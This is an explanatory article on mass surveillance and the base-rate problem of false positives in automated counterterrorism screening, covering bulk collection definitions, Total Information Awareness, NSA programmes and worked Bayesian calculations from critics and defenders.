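# Mass surveillance and the problem of false positives in automated threat detection

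## Bulk collection, automated screening and the argument from false alarms

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of all or much of a population, rather than particular suspects. No agency has the staff to read what millions of people write or follow everywhere they go, so agencies rely on software to pick out the few people or messages that a human should examine. The software misses some of the people it should find and flags others who have done nothing. These wrongful flags are called false positives, or false alarms, and people have argued about them since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Critics of mass screening hold that when the target is as rare as a terrorist plot, false alarms will far outnumber true ones even if the software is very accurate. Defenders answer that the critics misunderstand how agencies use the data.

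### Bulk and targeted collection

Bulk collection means gathering data about large numbers of people, most of whom are under no suspicion. It has proved hard to distinguish exactly from targeted collection. In a January 2014 directive, President Obama called collection "bulk" when an agency takes in large quantities of signals without a "discriminant", such as an email address or a search term, to narrow what it keeps. *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a National Research Council study that the office of the US intelligence chief requested, pointed out that under this definition, collecting everything that matches the word "Syria" would count as targeted, even though it would include data about vast numbers of people of no interest. The study also noted that recording a line that carries one person's traffic would count as bulk if the agency applied no search term.

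The Council proposed to define bulk collection by the resulting database instead. Collection is bulk if a significant portion of the data has nothing to do with the people an agency is currently watching. Under this definition, saving all email to and from an address found on an arrested terrorist's phone is targeted, and saving the email of everyone with an aol.com address is bulk. The Council admitted that "significant" is vague and that there is no sharp line between targeted and bulk collection. The US government has kept the older approach. A 2022 executive order still defines bulk collection by reference to identifiers and selection terms. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, quotes this definition.

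A modern cable carries many people's traffic mixed together, so software must inspect every passing item to decide which ones to keep. The National Research Council counts data as collected only once the government stores it. By that definition, an agency can screen people's data without ever "collecting" it, and people disagree about whether the inspection alone invades privacy.

Agencies also distinguish content, meaning what people say or write, from metadata, which for a phone call means the two numbers, the time and the duration. Metadata can suggest a good deal about a call but confirms little of it. In call records that the Council invented as an illustration, someone receives a call lasting under four minutes and rings a third number nineteen seconds after it ends. The Council notes that this might be a message passing through an intermediary, but it could just as well be a relative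 passing on family news. Another call was probably a pizza order, since the directory lists the number as a pizza shop.

### The four outcomes of a screening test

The vocabulary of false positives has a long history of use in medicine, and Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, explain it with a medical example. (Jeff Jonas was an IBM engineer, Jim Harper an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.) Suppose doctors test 300 million people for a disease that one person in a thousand has. The test flags 99 per cent of those who have the disease and wrongly flags 1 per cent of those who do not. Every person then falls into one of four groups:

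| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 297,000 (true positives) | 3,000 (false negatives) | 300,000 |
| Does not have it | 2,997,000 (false positives) | 296,703,000 (true negatives) | 299,700,000 |
| Total | 3,294,000 | 296,706,000 | 300,000,000 |

In threat detection, the counterpart of a patient with the disease is a target, meaning a person who is what the system is designed to find, whether or not anyone suspects them yet. (Intelligence agencies use the word more loosely, for anyone they have chosen to watch.) An alert marks a person, message or vehicle for attention. The base rate is the share of the screened population who are targets, here 0.1 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of targets whom the system flags, here 99 per cent, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom it flags, here 1 per cent. Precision, also called positive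 predictive value in statistics, is the share of alerts that are correct, here about 9 per cent. A test that errs on only one healthy person in a hundred is therefore wrong in roughly ten alerts out of eleven, which most people would not expect of a test advertised as "99 per cent accurate".

### Three uses of bulk data

An agency that holds records on a whole population can use them in quite different ways, and public debate often fails to distinguish three of these uses.

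Pattern-based search looks for unknown targets by flagging behaviour that analysts think resembles the behaviour of known ones. Within days of the September 2001 attacks, Seisint, a Florida data company, scored people on factors including age, gender, ethnicity, credit history, driving-licence records and links to pilots. Seifert (2006) reports in *Data Mining and Homeland Security* that the company gave the FBI and other agencies a list of 120,000 names with high "terrorism quotients". People could be listed without having been under any earlier suspicion. Seisint later credited the list with several arrests within a week and "scores" of others. Even if that claim is accurate, the arrests would be a tiny fraction of the 120,000 names.

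In watchlist matching, software compares people or vehicles with a list of those an agency already seeks. CAPPS, a screening system that most US airlines had adopted by 1998, compared each passenger's name with a list of known or suspected terrorists. The uncertainty was whether a passenger was the person on the list. CAPPS also applied rules to the details passengers gave when buying tickets, to select some passengers for extra security checks. This was closer to pattern-based search, so a single programme can combine both methods.

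Contact chaining starts from a seed, a phone number or other identifier that investigators have already linked to a suspect. If police find a number in an arrested bomber's phone, for example, an analyst can search the database for the numbers that have been in contact with it, and then for the numbers that have been in contact with those. American counterterrorism analysts generally begin with a seed, according to the National Research Council. They want bulk records because the relevant calls may have taken place long before a number came under suspicion. The Council observes that queries are often so constrained that analysts examine very little of the data their agency holds.

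Each method produces a different kind of false alarm, so an error rate measured for one is little help in estimating the others. A pattern-based search flags people who happen to behave like a terrorist, and a watchlist flags people who share a terrorist's name. Contact chaining flags anyone who was in touch with the suspect, including businesses such as a pizza shop.

Experts disagree about how firmly the uses can be kept apart. Jonas and Harper separate "subject-based" analysis, which traces links from known people or things, from pattern-based analysis, and they endorse only the former as a way to find terrorists. They cite the 2001 plot, in which the authorities already suspected two of the hijackers and knew they were in the country. The group shared addresses, phone numbers and payment cards, and one man booked his ticket with another's frequent-flyer number. Taipale (2007), the head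 of a technology-policy institute, calls the division largely false in his US Senate testimony, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. Sharing a frequent-flyer number with a known terrorist is a link to a suspect, but software may first have to search everybody's shared numbers to find it.

### How the dispute arose

Total Information Awareness (TIA), a Pentagon research project, brought the issue to public attention. It was the central project of the Information Awareness Office, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, set up in January 2002. The office was headed by John Poindexter, a retired admiral whom the public remembered from the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. Poindexter reasoned that terrorists planning an attack must make transactions, which leave a trace. His plan was a pure example of pattern-based search.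 As the National Academies' *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program* describes it, the idea was to search transactions en masse, including visa applications, car rentals and purchases of airline tickets and chemicals, for patterns that might indicate planning, and only then identify the individuals concerned. TIA also covered machine translation and tools for sharing work between agencies. DARPA budgeted $137.5 million for the office's projects in the 2003 fiscal year, including $10 million for joining them into one system.

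News of the project spread in November 2002 and opposition followed quickly. Most of it concerned privacy, but computer scientists also objected that the system would produce false alarms. USACM's *Letter from ACM Senate Committee on Armed Services Leaders* (2003), from the policy committee of a computing society, warned that even a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy could wrongly identify 3 million citizens a year. In March 2003 the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* devoted a section to the problem. It described a hypothetical database that DARPA had already narrowed to a million cases, 5,000 of them terrorists, and a system that flagged 30 per cent of the terrorists and 30 per cent of everyone else. The system would correctly flag 1,500 terrorists, but investigators would also face 298,500 false alarms.

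The Service called these assumptions optimistic, which is odd because they describe a system that flags the same share of terrorists as of innocent people. Such a system does no better than drawing names at random, and its one correct alert in 200 just reproduces the base rate. The example shows how much work a large number of alerts creates, but it is a poor guide to a system that can tell the two groups apart at all. DARPA told the Service that worries about false leads were exaggerated, because TIA would tag suspects only after multiple checks.

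Congress demanded a full account of the Total Information Awareness (TIA) program by 20 May 2003. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) changed "Total" to "Terrorism" because the old name had led some people to think the government meant to compile dossiers on citizens. DARPA said that its tests used only artificial data or intelligence that the government had obtained lawfully, and it promised to demonstrate the accuracy of the search tools before any agency deployed them. Congress cut off the funding in September 2003. It made an exception for counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex, but agencies could deploy these only overseas or against people who were not US citizens. According to the National Academies, which relied on reporting by the *National Journal*, much of the research then moved to a group that builds technology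 mainly for the National Security Agency (NSA). DARPA's evaluation results never became public, so TIA provided no measured error rate and both sides of the debate relied on hypothetical figures.

In December 2005 the press disclosed that the government had been intercepting the contents of international communications from inside the United States without going through the special court that oversees such surveillance. The disclosure revived the argument from false alarms, now applied to this program. In his March 2006 essay *Data Mining for Terrorists*, the security writer Bruce Schneier cited a *New York Times* report that the NSA's computers had produced thousands of tips a month, and wrote that every one had been a false alarm.

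The disclosures by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, began in June 2013 and revealed two further programmes, which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) compares. Under one, named after Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the NSA collected the metadata of domestic phone calls in bulk. Official reviewers later judged this programme not valuable enough to justify the loss of privacy. Under the other, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government collected the contents of calls and emails, using identifiers such as the email addresses of particular foreigners whom it believed to be abroad. Critics had developed the argument from false alarms against pattern-based search, but the phone-records programme was built for contact chaining. Its rules let analysts query the records only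 from a seed that they had reason to link to a foreign terrorist organisation.

### The argument and the main replies

Schneier's essay and Jonas and Harper's paper, both from 2006, give the standard five-step argument from false alarms.

1. Targets are very rare. The press once reported an FBI estimate of 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the United States; the government later dismissed it, and experts thought hundreds more likely.
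2. The false-positive rate cannot be pushed far enough below the base rate. If 300 people in a population of 300 million are targets, a system that caught them all would have to flag fewer than 300 innocent people, or one in a million, for most of its alerts to be right. Card companies can tune their fraud detection on many thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks are few and each differs from the last.
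3. So most alerts are false.
4. Following them up uses capacity needed for real threats. Investigators who work through a list of innocent people are not pursuing leads that come from actual intelligence.
5. Being flagged harms innocent people. A false alarm about a credit card costs its holder a phone call. A false alarm about terrorism can bring an investigation, surveillance or a place on a screening list.

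Step 3 follows arithmetically from the first two, and the other steps are empirical claims. Jonas and Harper conclude that agencies should stop searching for terrorists by pattern and instead follow leads from known suspects. An argument against bulk collection itself needs another premise, because an agency could hold the same records and use them only for matching or chaining.

Defenders answer the first step by saying that agencies screen in stages, so that each later, more resource-intensive check deals with a smaller group in which targets are less rare. Taipale answers the second by arguing that software can learn from the more common acts that precede an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases, and that links between people carry information that separate records lack. He adds that a system can rank people by priority instead of sorting them into suspects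 and non-suspects. He answers the fourth step by arguing that any appreciable improvement over chance helps an agency assign its limited staff, and the fifth by arguing that an alert should only prompt a closer look and never serve as proof of guilt. The defence of bulk collection itself comes from the National Research Council, which says that when a new suspect comes to light, an agency can answer questions about that person's past only from records it has already gathered, and that no software technique can fully replace those records.

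## Why most alerts about a rare threat are false

Both sides of the debate accept that most alerts are false when targets are rare enough. Taipale told the Senate that this was "commonly agreed" and gave an example in round numbers.

### Counting the alerts

Suppose a system screens the whole US population of about 300 million, and 3,000 of them are terrorists. The base rate is 1 in 100,000. The system is 99.9 per cent accurate, which here means that it flags 99.9 per cent of the terrorists and does not flag 99.9 per cent of everyone else.

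The system flags 2,997 of the 3,000 terrorists. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 299,997,000 innocent people, which comes to 299,997. Of the 302,994 total alerts, 2,997 are correct, so precision is about 1 per cent. Investigators would have to check about 100 innocent people for every terrorist they found.

The system is 999 times as likely to flag a given terrorist as a given innocent person, but there are 99,999 innocent people for every terrorist, so it produces about 100 false alerts for every true one. The size of the country makes no difference if the proportion of terrorists stays the same. A country of 30 million people with 300 terrorists would have a tenth as many true and false alerts, and precision would still be 1 per cent.

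### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence is in. Here the hypothesis is that a person is a target and the evidence is an alert. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate. The share of the population who are targets and whom the system flags is *b* × *s*. The share who are innocent and whom it flags anyway is (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the correct alerts divided by all the alerts:

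precision = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

In Taipale's example this is 0.00000999 ÷ (0.00000999 + 0.00099999), or 0.99 per cent, the same answer as before.

The rule is easier to use in terms of odds. If 1 person in 100,000 is a target, the odds that a random person is one are 1 to 99,999. Dividing the share of flagged targets by the share of flagged innocents gives:

odds after an alert = odds before × (*s* ÷ *f*)

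Statisticians call *s* ÷ *f* the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly an alert counts as evidence, whatever the base rate. In the example it is 0.999 ÷ 0.001, or 999, so an alert raises the odds of a real threat from 1:99,999 to about 1:100.

How often a failed lie detector test is right depends heavily on the starting odds that the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical polygraph that catches half of those who are lying. The Council's figures imply that it also fails between 11 and 12 per cent of those who are telling the truth, which gives a likelihood ratio of a little over 4. If police use it on suspects who are as likely as not to be guilty, a failed test raises the odds of guilt from even to about 4 to 1, and 81 per cent of those who fail are lying. If an agency uses the same test to screen staff of whom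 1 in 1,000 is lying, only about 0.4 per cent of those who fail are lying. The Council compared tests of different quality, with different pass marks, and found that the base rate had by far the largest effect on the number of false positives for each liar caught.

### How low the false-positive rate must be

Half of all alerts are correct when the odds after an alert are 1 to 1. Setting the odds formula to 1 and solving for the false-positive rate gives *f* = *s* × *b* ÷ (1 − *b*), which for a rare target is very nearly the sensitivity times the base rate. In the 300-million example, this is about 1 in 100,000, one-hundredth of the rate Taipale assumed. The table keeps his population, his 3,000 terrorists and his sensitivity, and varies only the false-positive rate.

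| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,999,970 | 2,997 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 299,997 | 2,997 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,997 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 | 2,997 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 | 2,997 | 91% |

Parra-Arnau and Castelluccia's *Dataveillance and the False-Positive Paradox* gives the rule of thumb that false alerts outnumber correct ones when the base rate is lower than the false-positive rate. The rule works for a system that catches nearly every target. If a system catches only 40 per cent of targets, its false-positive rate must be below 40 per cent of the base rate for correct alerts to outnumber false ones. They wrote the paper after France had passed a law allowing automated analysis of internet metadata, and they made an assumption they called paranoid, that 70,000 of France's 70 million people were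 terrorists. Even then, a system with 99 per cent sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent would be right in only one alert out of six.

Lowering the false-positive rate can improve precision much more than raising sensitivity. A system that already catches half the targets can at most double its correct alerts, but its false alarms could fall by any factor. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this point about software that watches a computer network for break-ins. Axelsson discussed it at greater length a year later.

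Axelsson imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users that logs a million records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Counting every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70 per cent, 58 per cent would be real. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the network's one security officer would face 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 per cent of all alarms would be real.

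*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* then compared this standard with published tests of real detectors. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best of those that looked for signs of known attacks came close to meeting the standard. Axelsson was unsure how well these results would apply to working networks, partly because detection rates fell sharply when the testers tried attacks that were new to the software.

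Some kinds of software can reach such low rates. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 1 in 57,000 for a system used by British police, with a list of 1,800 wanted faces. However, comparing a face with a photograph is a much better defined task than recognising someone who is planning an attack.

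Demanding stronger evidence before raising an alert usually reduces false alarms, but the system then misses more targets. CBS News reported an example from the polygraph study, in which a workforce of 10,000 includes ten spies. With a pass mark that catches eight of the spies, about 1,600 honest employees also fail. Lowering the pass mark so that only 39 honest employees fail raises precision from 0.5 per cent to about 5 per cent, but eight of the ten spies then pass.

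### The published calculations

Critics of mass screening have published many versions of this calculation. Their results range from about three to a billion false alarms for each correct alert, mainly because the critics made different assumptions about what the system screens and how often it errs.

USACM reached its figure of 3 million people a year by assuming that Total Information Awareness would process everyone's records once a month and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of people each time. USACM's computer scientists thought an error rate this low was unachievable in practice. The US population was then about 290 million, so the system would flag about 290,000 innocent people a month. USACM gave no number of terrorists in its letter, so we cannot use it to calculate what share of the people flagged would be terrorists.

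Later that year Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, in *Information Awareness*, pointed out that the yearly total depends on treating each month's errors as largely independent, as if someone flagged in January were no more likely than anyone else to be flagged in February. But a person whose habits set off the system once, such as someone who often wires money to relatives abroad, would probably set it off again. If the errors repeated perfectly, the system would flag the same 290,000 people every month, and the yearly total would be no higher. Jensen and colleagues concluded that the assumption could inflate the figure as much as tenfold. Even a tenth of 3 million is 300,000 people, and the correction doesn't raise the precision of a single month's screening.

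Jensen and colleagues also quote a *Scientific American* editorial that assumed 1,000 terrorists and a 99 per cent success rate, and arrived at 2.8 million innocent suspects. *Until Proven Guilty* (Savage and Wainer, 2008) applies the same rate to imaginary wiretap software that could recognise a terrorist from the first three words of a phone call and summon the FBI. With 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people, about 999 of every 1,000 people it reported would be innocent. Savage and Wainer, both statisticians, say they were surprised to find that half of the suspects would still be innocent if one person in ten were a terrorist and the software were 90 per cent accurate.

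In a March 2006 essay, Schneier counted events instead of people. He assumed that each American generated about ten emails, calls, purchases and other events a day, or roughly a trillion a year across the country, and that ten of these belonged to real plots. A system with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would raise 27 million false alarms a day, and a billion for every plot it found. Even with 99.9999 per cent accuracy, which he called "absurd", it would raise 2,750 false alarms a day.

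These figures look far worse than Taipale's, but much of the difference arises because the error rate applies to events rather than people. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent per event produces about 33 false alarms a year for every person in the country, so 99 per cent accuracy per event does not mean 99 per cent accuracy in finding terrorists. Even the "absurd" version raises a million false alarms a year. If each fell on a different person, it would flag about one American in 300, more than three times the share in Taipale's example. Schneier also assumed that each plot produced only one event. A plot that left a hundred traces would give the system a hundred chances to detect it, though at a 1 per cent error rate there would still be ten million false alarms for each correct one.

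The choice of unit also skews his comparison with credit-card fraud, where he thinks data mining works well. He notes that thieves misuse about 1 per cent of the 900 million cards in the United States each year. A reader who commented on the essay objected that this share of cards is not comparable with his figure for terrorism, which is a share of events. The share of purchases that are fraudulent is much smaller than the share of cards that are misused.

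In *The Politics of Paranoia and Intimidation*, Rudmin (2006), a psychologist at the University of Tromsø, returned to counting people, assuming 1,000 terrorists among 300 million Americans. He assumed a lower false-alarm rate than the other critics did. In his first case, the NSA identifies 40 per cent of the terrorists and wrongly flags 1 innocent person in 10,000. That gives 400 correct alerts and 30,000 false ones, a precision of 1.3 per cent. Increasing the sensitivity to 70 per cent raises precision only to 2.3 per cent. In his most favourable case, with 90 per cent sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision reaches 23 per cent.

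| Source | What the system screens | Targets | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | False alarms per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelsson | Events on a network | 2 in 100,000 | 70% | 0.001% | 0.7 |
| USACM | People, monthly | Not given | Not given | 0.1% | Unknown |
| Schneier | Events | 10 in 1 trillion | 99.9% | 1% | 1 billion |
| Rudmin, first case | People | 1,000 in 300 million | 40% | 0.01% | 75 |
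| Rudmin, best case | People | 1,000 in 300 million | 90% | 0.001% | 3.3 |
| Taipale | People | 3,000 in 300 million | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Savage and Wainer | People | 3,000 in 300 million | 99% | 1% | 1,010 |

All the error rates in the table were chosen to illustrate the problem, usually with the caveat that a real system would do worse. None comes from a working counterterrorism system.

### Accuracy, false-positive rate and the share of alerts that are false

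Public discussion often confuses accuracy, the false-positive rate and the share of alerts that are false. Accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of everyone screened whom the system classifies correctly. In Taipale's example, accuracy is 99.9 per cent, the false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent and 99 per cent of alerts are false. The last two figures are based on the same 299,997 mistakes, divided by the number of innocent people for the false-positive rate and by the number of alerts for the share of alerts that are false.

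Accuracy is a nearly useless measure of a search for something rare. A system that never flagged anyone would be wrong only about the 3,000 terrorists, so it would be 99.999 per cent accurate, better than the system in the example.

Spiked's *Why mass surveillance misses terrorists* (2015) confuses the share of alerts that are false with the share of all test results that are wrong, which favours the critics' case. It assumes that one person in a million is a terrorist and concludes that a test with 99 per cent accuracy is "wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000". About 9,999 of every 10,000 alerts would be false, but the test would still be right about 990,000 of the million people who took it. Techdirt's *Why Requiring Social Networks To Monitor Posts To Spot Terrorists Will Make* (2014) makes a simpler mistake when it reports a British version of the calculation, with 100 terrorists and a 99.9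 per cent accurate algorithm. It gives the false-positive rate as 0.01 per cent and the number of people wrongly flagged as 60,000, but in a country of just over 60 million people, that number requires a rate of 0.1 per cent.

Academics at the University of Essex reviewed the London Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition. According to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, only eight of the 42 matches they evaluated were correct, so 81 per cent of the alerts were false. The force said that its error rate was 0.1 per cent. Verdict explains that the police divided the number of wrong matches by all the faces scanned, while the academics divided it by the number of matches. Both rates can be right, but an officer deciding whether to stop someone because of an alert needs the academics' figure. The police figure is more relevant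 to someone deciding whether to walk past the camera.

### Whether detection is "logically impossible"

Rudmin concluded that it is "logically impossible" for mass surveillance to be an effective way of finding terrorists, because they are so rare and the NSA will never identify every one or avoid every false alarm. This is a much stronger claim than that most alerts would be false. Schneier endorsed Rudmin's analysis that July in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, calling it a more formal version of his own.

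The conclusion does not follow, for two reasons. First, precision depends on how imperfect the test is, so even an imperfect test for a rare target can have high precision. If the false-positive rate in Rudmin's most favourable case fell from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, there would be 900 correct alerts and 300 false ones, and precision would be 75 per cent. It may well be that no system can achieve this for terrorism, but showing that would require evidence about both terrorists and software. Axelsson was more careful about his own field. He wrote that much work remained before anyone could show that intrusion detectors would meet his standard, and just as much before anyone could prove that they never would.

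An alert can be useful even when its precision is low. Rudmin compares a precision of 50 per cent to "guessing the flip of a coin" and dismisses 23 per cent as well below that. Several readers of Schneier's post spotted the mistake. Flipping a coin for every American would flag 150 million people, about 500 of them terrorists, so the precision would be 1 in 300,000, the same as the base rate. An alert with a precision of 23 per cent is about 69,000 times better than that. Even in Rudmin's first case, a flagged person is nearly 4,000 times as likely to be a terrorist as someone picked at random. In Taipale's example the improvement is almost a thousandfold, because the system narrows 300 million people to about 300,000 and misses only three of the 3,000 terrorists.

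Rudmin's own figures show that precision is a poor measure of a test's quality. He calculates that the NSA could easily identify Americans who wanted President Bush impeached, who made up 30 per cent of voters in a poll, and he suggests that mass surveillance suits political spying better than counterterrorism. He assumes 90 per cent sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, which gives a precision of about 97 per cent. The political test is far weaker than the one in his first terrorism case, with a likelihood ratio of 90 compared with 4,000, but its alerts are nearly always right because what it looks for is so common.

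As Jack, a contributor to a physics mailing list, complained at the time, Rudmin never says how precise an alert would have to be for the system to count as effective. Michael Tanji, who spent nearly 20 years in US intelligence, objected that the critics assume agencies use only one technique and would rather have no information than a little. A commenter on Schneier's post argued from decision theory that no probability is too low to be useful until someone has decided how bad it is to miss a terrorist and how bad it is to suspect an innocent person. Savage and Wainer, who share the critics' concern, also deny that testing for terrorists is always fruitless. They recommend using other information to shrink the group before applying the test, which is close to what defenders mean by screening in stages.

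The same reasoning applies to the defenders. The National Research Council warned that a test can beat guesswork and still not be worth using, because of the harm its mistakes do. A thousandfold improvement on a base rate of 1 in 100,000 still leaves about 100 innocent people flagged for every terrorist. Both the thousandfold improvement and the 299,997 false alarms are hypothetical, since they follow from the 99.9 per cent accuracy that Taipale assumed for illustration.

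## Predicting unknown threats from patterns of behaviour

Bayes' rule gives the false-positive rate that a system would need. Whether any system could reach that rate depends on how much terrorists differ from everyone else in the records an agency holds, and on whether anyone can learn those differences before an attack. Pattern-based search starts without a known suspect. Its critics argue that there are few past plots to learn from, that innocent people match suspicious patterns by chance, and that terrorists can change their habits.

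### Too few past cases

Software that sorts people into groups usually learns from a training set, a collection of correctly labelled past cases. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) describes airport baggage screening as a case where this should work well. Passengers often pack forbidden items, sometimes by mistake, so there are plenty of examples. Inspectors can open a suspicious bag to check whether the software was right, and they can plant forbidden items to create more examples.

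The Council's committee knew of no comparable data on terrorism, meaning correctly labelled records of both terrorists and ordinary people. Without such data, a detection system is hard to build and equally hard to test. Investigators can check a sample of the people the software flags to see how many are real threats, though this takes a lot of work. Finding out how many terrorists the software missed is much harder, because nobody knows who they are.

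Jonas and Harper think past attacks are too few and too varied to learn from, and they also warn that success in hindsight proves little. After September 2001, Hank Asher, the owner of Seisint, searched the company's data for terrorists, using religion as one of his criteria. One early search returned 32,000 people. Asher eventually listed the 1,200 he thought most dangerous, including five of the 19 hijackers.

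The list had a sensitivity of 26 per cent. Its precision was only 0.4 per cent, but a person on it was still about 65,000 times as likely to be a hijacker as a random American. However, Asher made the list when the attackers and their methods were already known. Anyone who knows how an attack happened can choose criteria that fit it, and those criteria may be useless for predicting the next one.

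Jonas and Harper also draw a comparison with marketing, where retailers can study millions of purchases, yet only a few per cent of the people they pick as likely customers respond, so more than nine in ten of their choices are wrong. Taipale replies that the response rate on its own is a poor measure of success. Suppose that all of a shop's customers own mid-priced homes, and that 5 per cent of such homeowners shop there. If the shop opens a branch in a new town, writes to the owners of mid-priced homes there and gets a 5 per cent response, it has done as well as in its old market. If those owners make up half the town, the shop has also doubled the 2.5 per cent response it would have got by writing to everyone, a gain that data miners call "lift".

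Taipale is right about the response rate, but the example also shows that a search for terrorists needs a far larger improvement than commercial data mining does. Doubling the response rate can pay for a marketing campaign. For half its alerts to be correct, a search for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people must multiply the odds of finding one by about 100,000.

The National Research Council concluded that automated terrorist identification, in which software searches large databases for any anomaly that might signal a plot, was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". It was more hopeful about searches for a pattern that analysts already have reason to suspect. They might know the pattern from an earlier attack, or, if there are only a few ways to attack a particular target, they might work out what an attack would require. The committee thought that even a search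 that finds only repeats of old plots would be useful, because it would push terrorists towards methods they had not tried before. According to the National Academies, some accounts of Total Information Awareness describe a similar plan to protect a small number of high-value targets in ways that would force attackers to proceed along predictable lines.

### Learning from preparations and simulated plots

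Taipale has two answers to the shortage of cases. The first is to learn from the more common acts that lead up to an attack, such as identity theft, recruitment and surveillance of possible targets. An agency could build a separate model to detect each of these acts, without needing examples of completed attacks, and then combine the results in an ensemble classifier.

Software can learn to recognise identity theft because police have many confirmed cases to train it on. But even a model that found every identity thief and nobody else would be a poor detector of terrorists, because nearly all identity thieves just want money. Other models, combined with this one, would have to distinguish the terrorists from the rest.

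Suppose that one non-terrorist in a thousand does each of three suspicious things. If the three are unrelated, only one non-terrorist in a billion will do all of them, so a system that looks for the combination will raise almost no false alarms. In practice they are related, because smugglers and fraudsters also use false documents, front businesses and unusual money transfers. The combination might therefore identify organised crime much better than terrorism. To estimate how many terrorists the system would catch, analysts also need to know how many of them do all three things, and there are too few known cases to measure this reliably.

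Taipale's other answer is red-teaming, in which experts play terrorists and plan attacks to give analysts patterns to look for. Critics dismiss the results as movie plots. Taipale says these critics misunderstand red teams, which study previous attacks, current intelligence and the training material that jihadist websites publish.

The National Research Council's committee also saw a use for adding the records of fictitious terrorists to a large database to test whether the software finds them. Researchers could do the same with the records of the September 2001 hijackers, and the committee considered success on past events a minimum requirement for any new tool. However, a test with invented terrorists can only show that the software finds the kind of terrorist its designers imagined. Similarly, software that learns from experts' judgments will probably miss any plot that the experts would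 miss.

### Chance matches across many kinds of data

An agency without a training set can look for anomalies, but people often do unusual things. They travel to new places, withdraw more money than usual and phone someone for the first time. The committee pointed out that, statistically, the more characteristics software considers together, the more likely a person's particular combination is to look unusual. Adding more types of data can therefore produce more false alarms.

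Terrorists may not look unusual. *NRC Report*, a 2008 post by the search-software specialist Daniel Tunkelang on the blog The Noisy Channel, defended further research, arguing that low-tech methods also produce false positives. One commenter replied that a farmer often buys fertiliser and his friend may well rent a van, and that neither transaction is an anomaly until the two men use the fertiliser and the van to make a bomb.

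Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, calculated how quickly chance matches accumulate in a hypothetical system that checks everyone against 1,000 indicators, such as visits to places where crimes have occurred. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each indicator, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

Fifteen matches are weaker evidence than they may sound, because any 15 of the 1,000 indicators will do. The chance that an innocent person would match 15 particular indicators is 0.005 to the power of 15, or about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>, but there are about 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> ways to choose 15 indicators from 1,000. The average innocent person matches 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 indicators by chance, so the threshold is only three times the average.

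The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare and independent events, gives the share of innocent people who reach 15 matches when the average is 5:

*f* = e<sup>−5</sup> × (5<sup>15</sup>/15! + 5<sup>16</sup>/16! + 5<sup>17</sup>/17! + …) ≈ 0.000226

In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226, and in a country of 300 million, it would flag about 68,000.

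The difference between searching for 15 particular indicators and searching for any 15 helps explain why the National Research Council was more hopeful about patterns that analysts specify in advance. A search for one exact combination produces very few chance matches, but analysts who don't know which combination to look for have to accept many combinations, and each one brings in a few more innocent people.

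### Whether a higher threshold solves the problem

Pollanen also claims that beyond a critical scale, no adjustment of the threshold can prevent such a system from failing, but the example suggests otherwise. We can use the same formula to calculate the number of false alarms at higher thresholds and, if we assume an average number of matches for targets, the share of targets the system would catch. The averages below, 20 and 10, are illustrative.

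| Matches needed | False alarms per million people | False alarms in 300 million | Sensitivity if targets average 20 matches | Sensitivity if targets average 10 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 226 | 68,000 | 90% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.35 | 104 | 53% | 0.3% |
| 25 | 0.00016 | 0.05 | 16% | 0.005% |

A threshold of 25 nearly eliminates false alarms, since only about one innocent person in six billion would reach it. It also misses targets, and how many it misses depends on how much they stand out. Suppose there are 3,000 targets among 300 million people. If targets average 20 matches, a threshold of 20 would produce about 1,590 correct alerts and 104 false ones, which would be a very good result. If they average 10, the same threshold would catch only about ten of the 3,000, and more than 90 per cent of alerts would be false.

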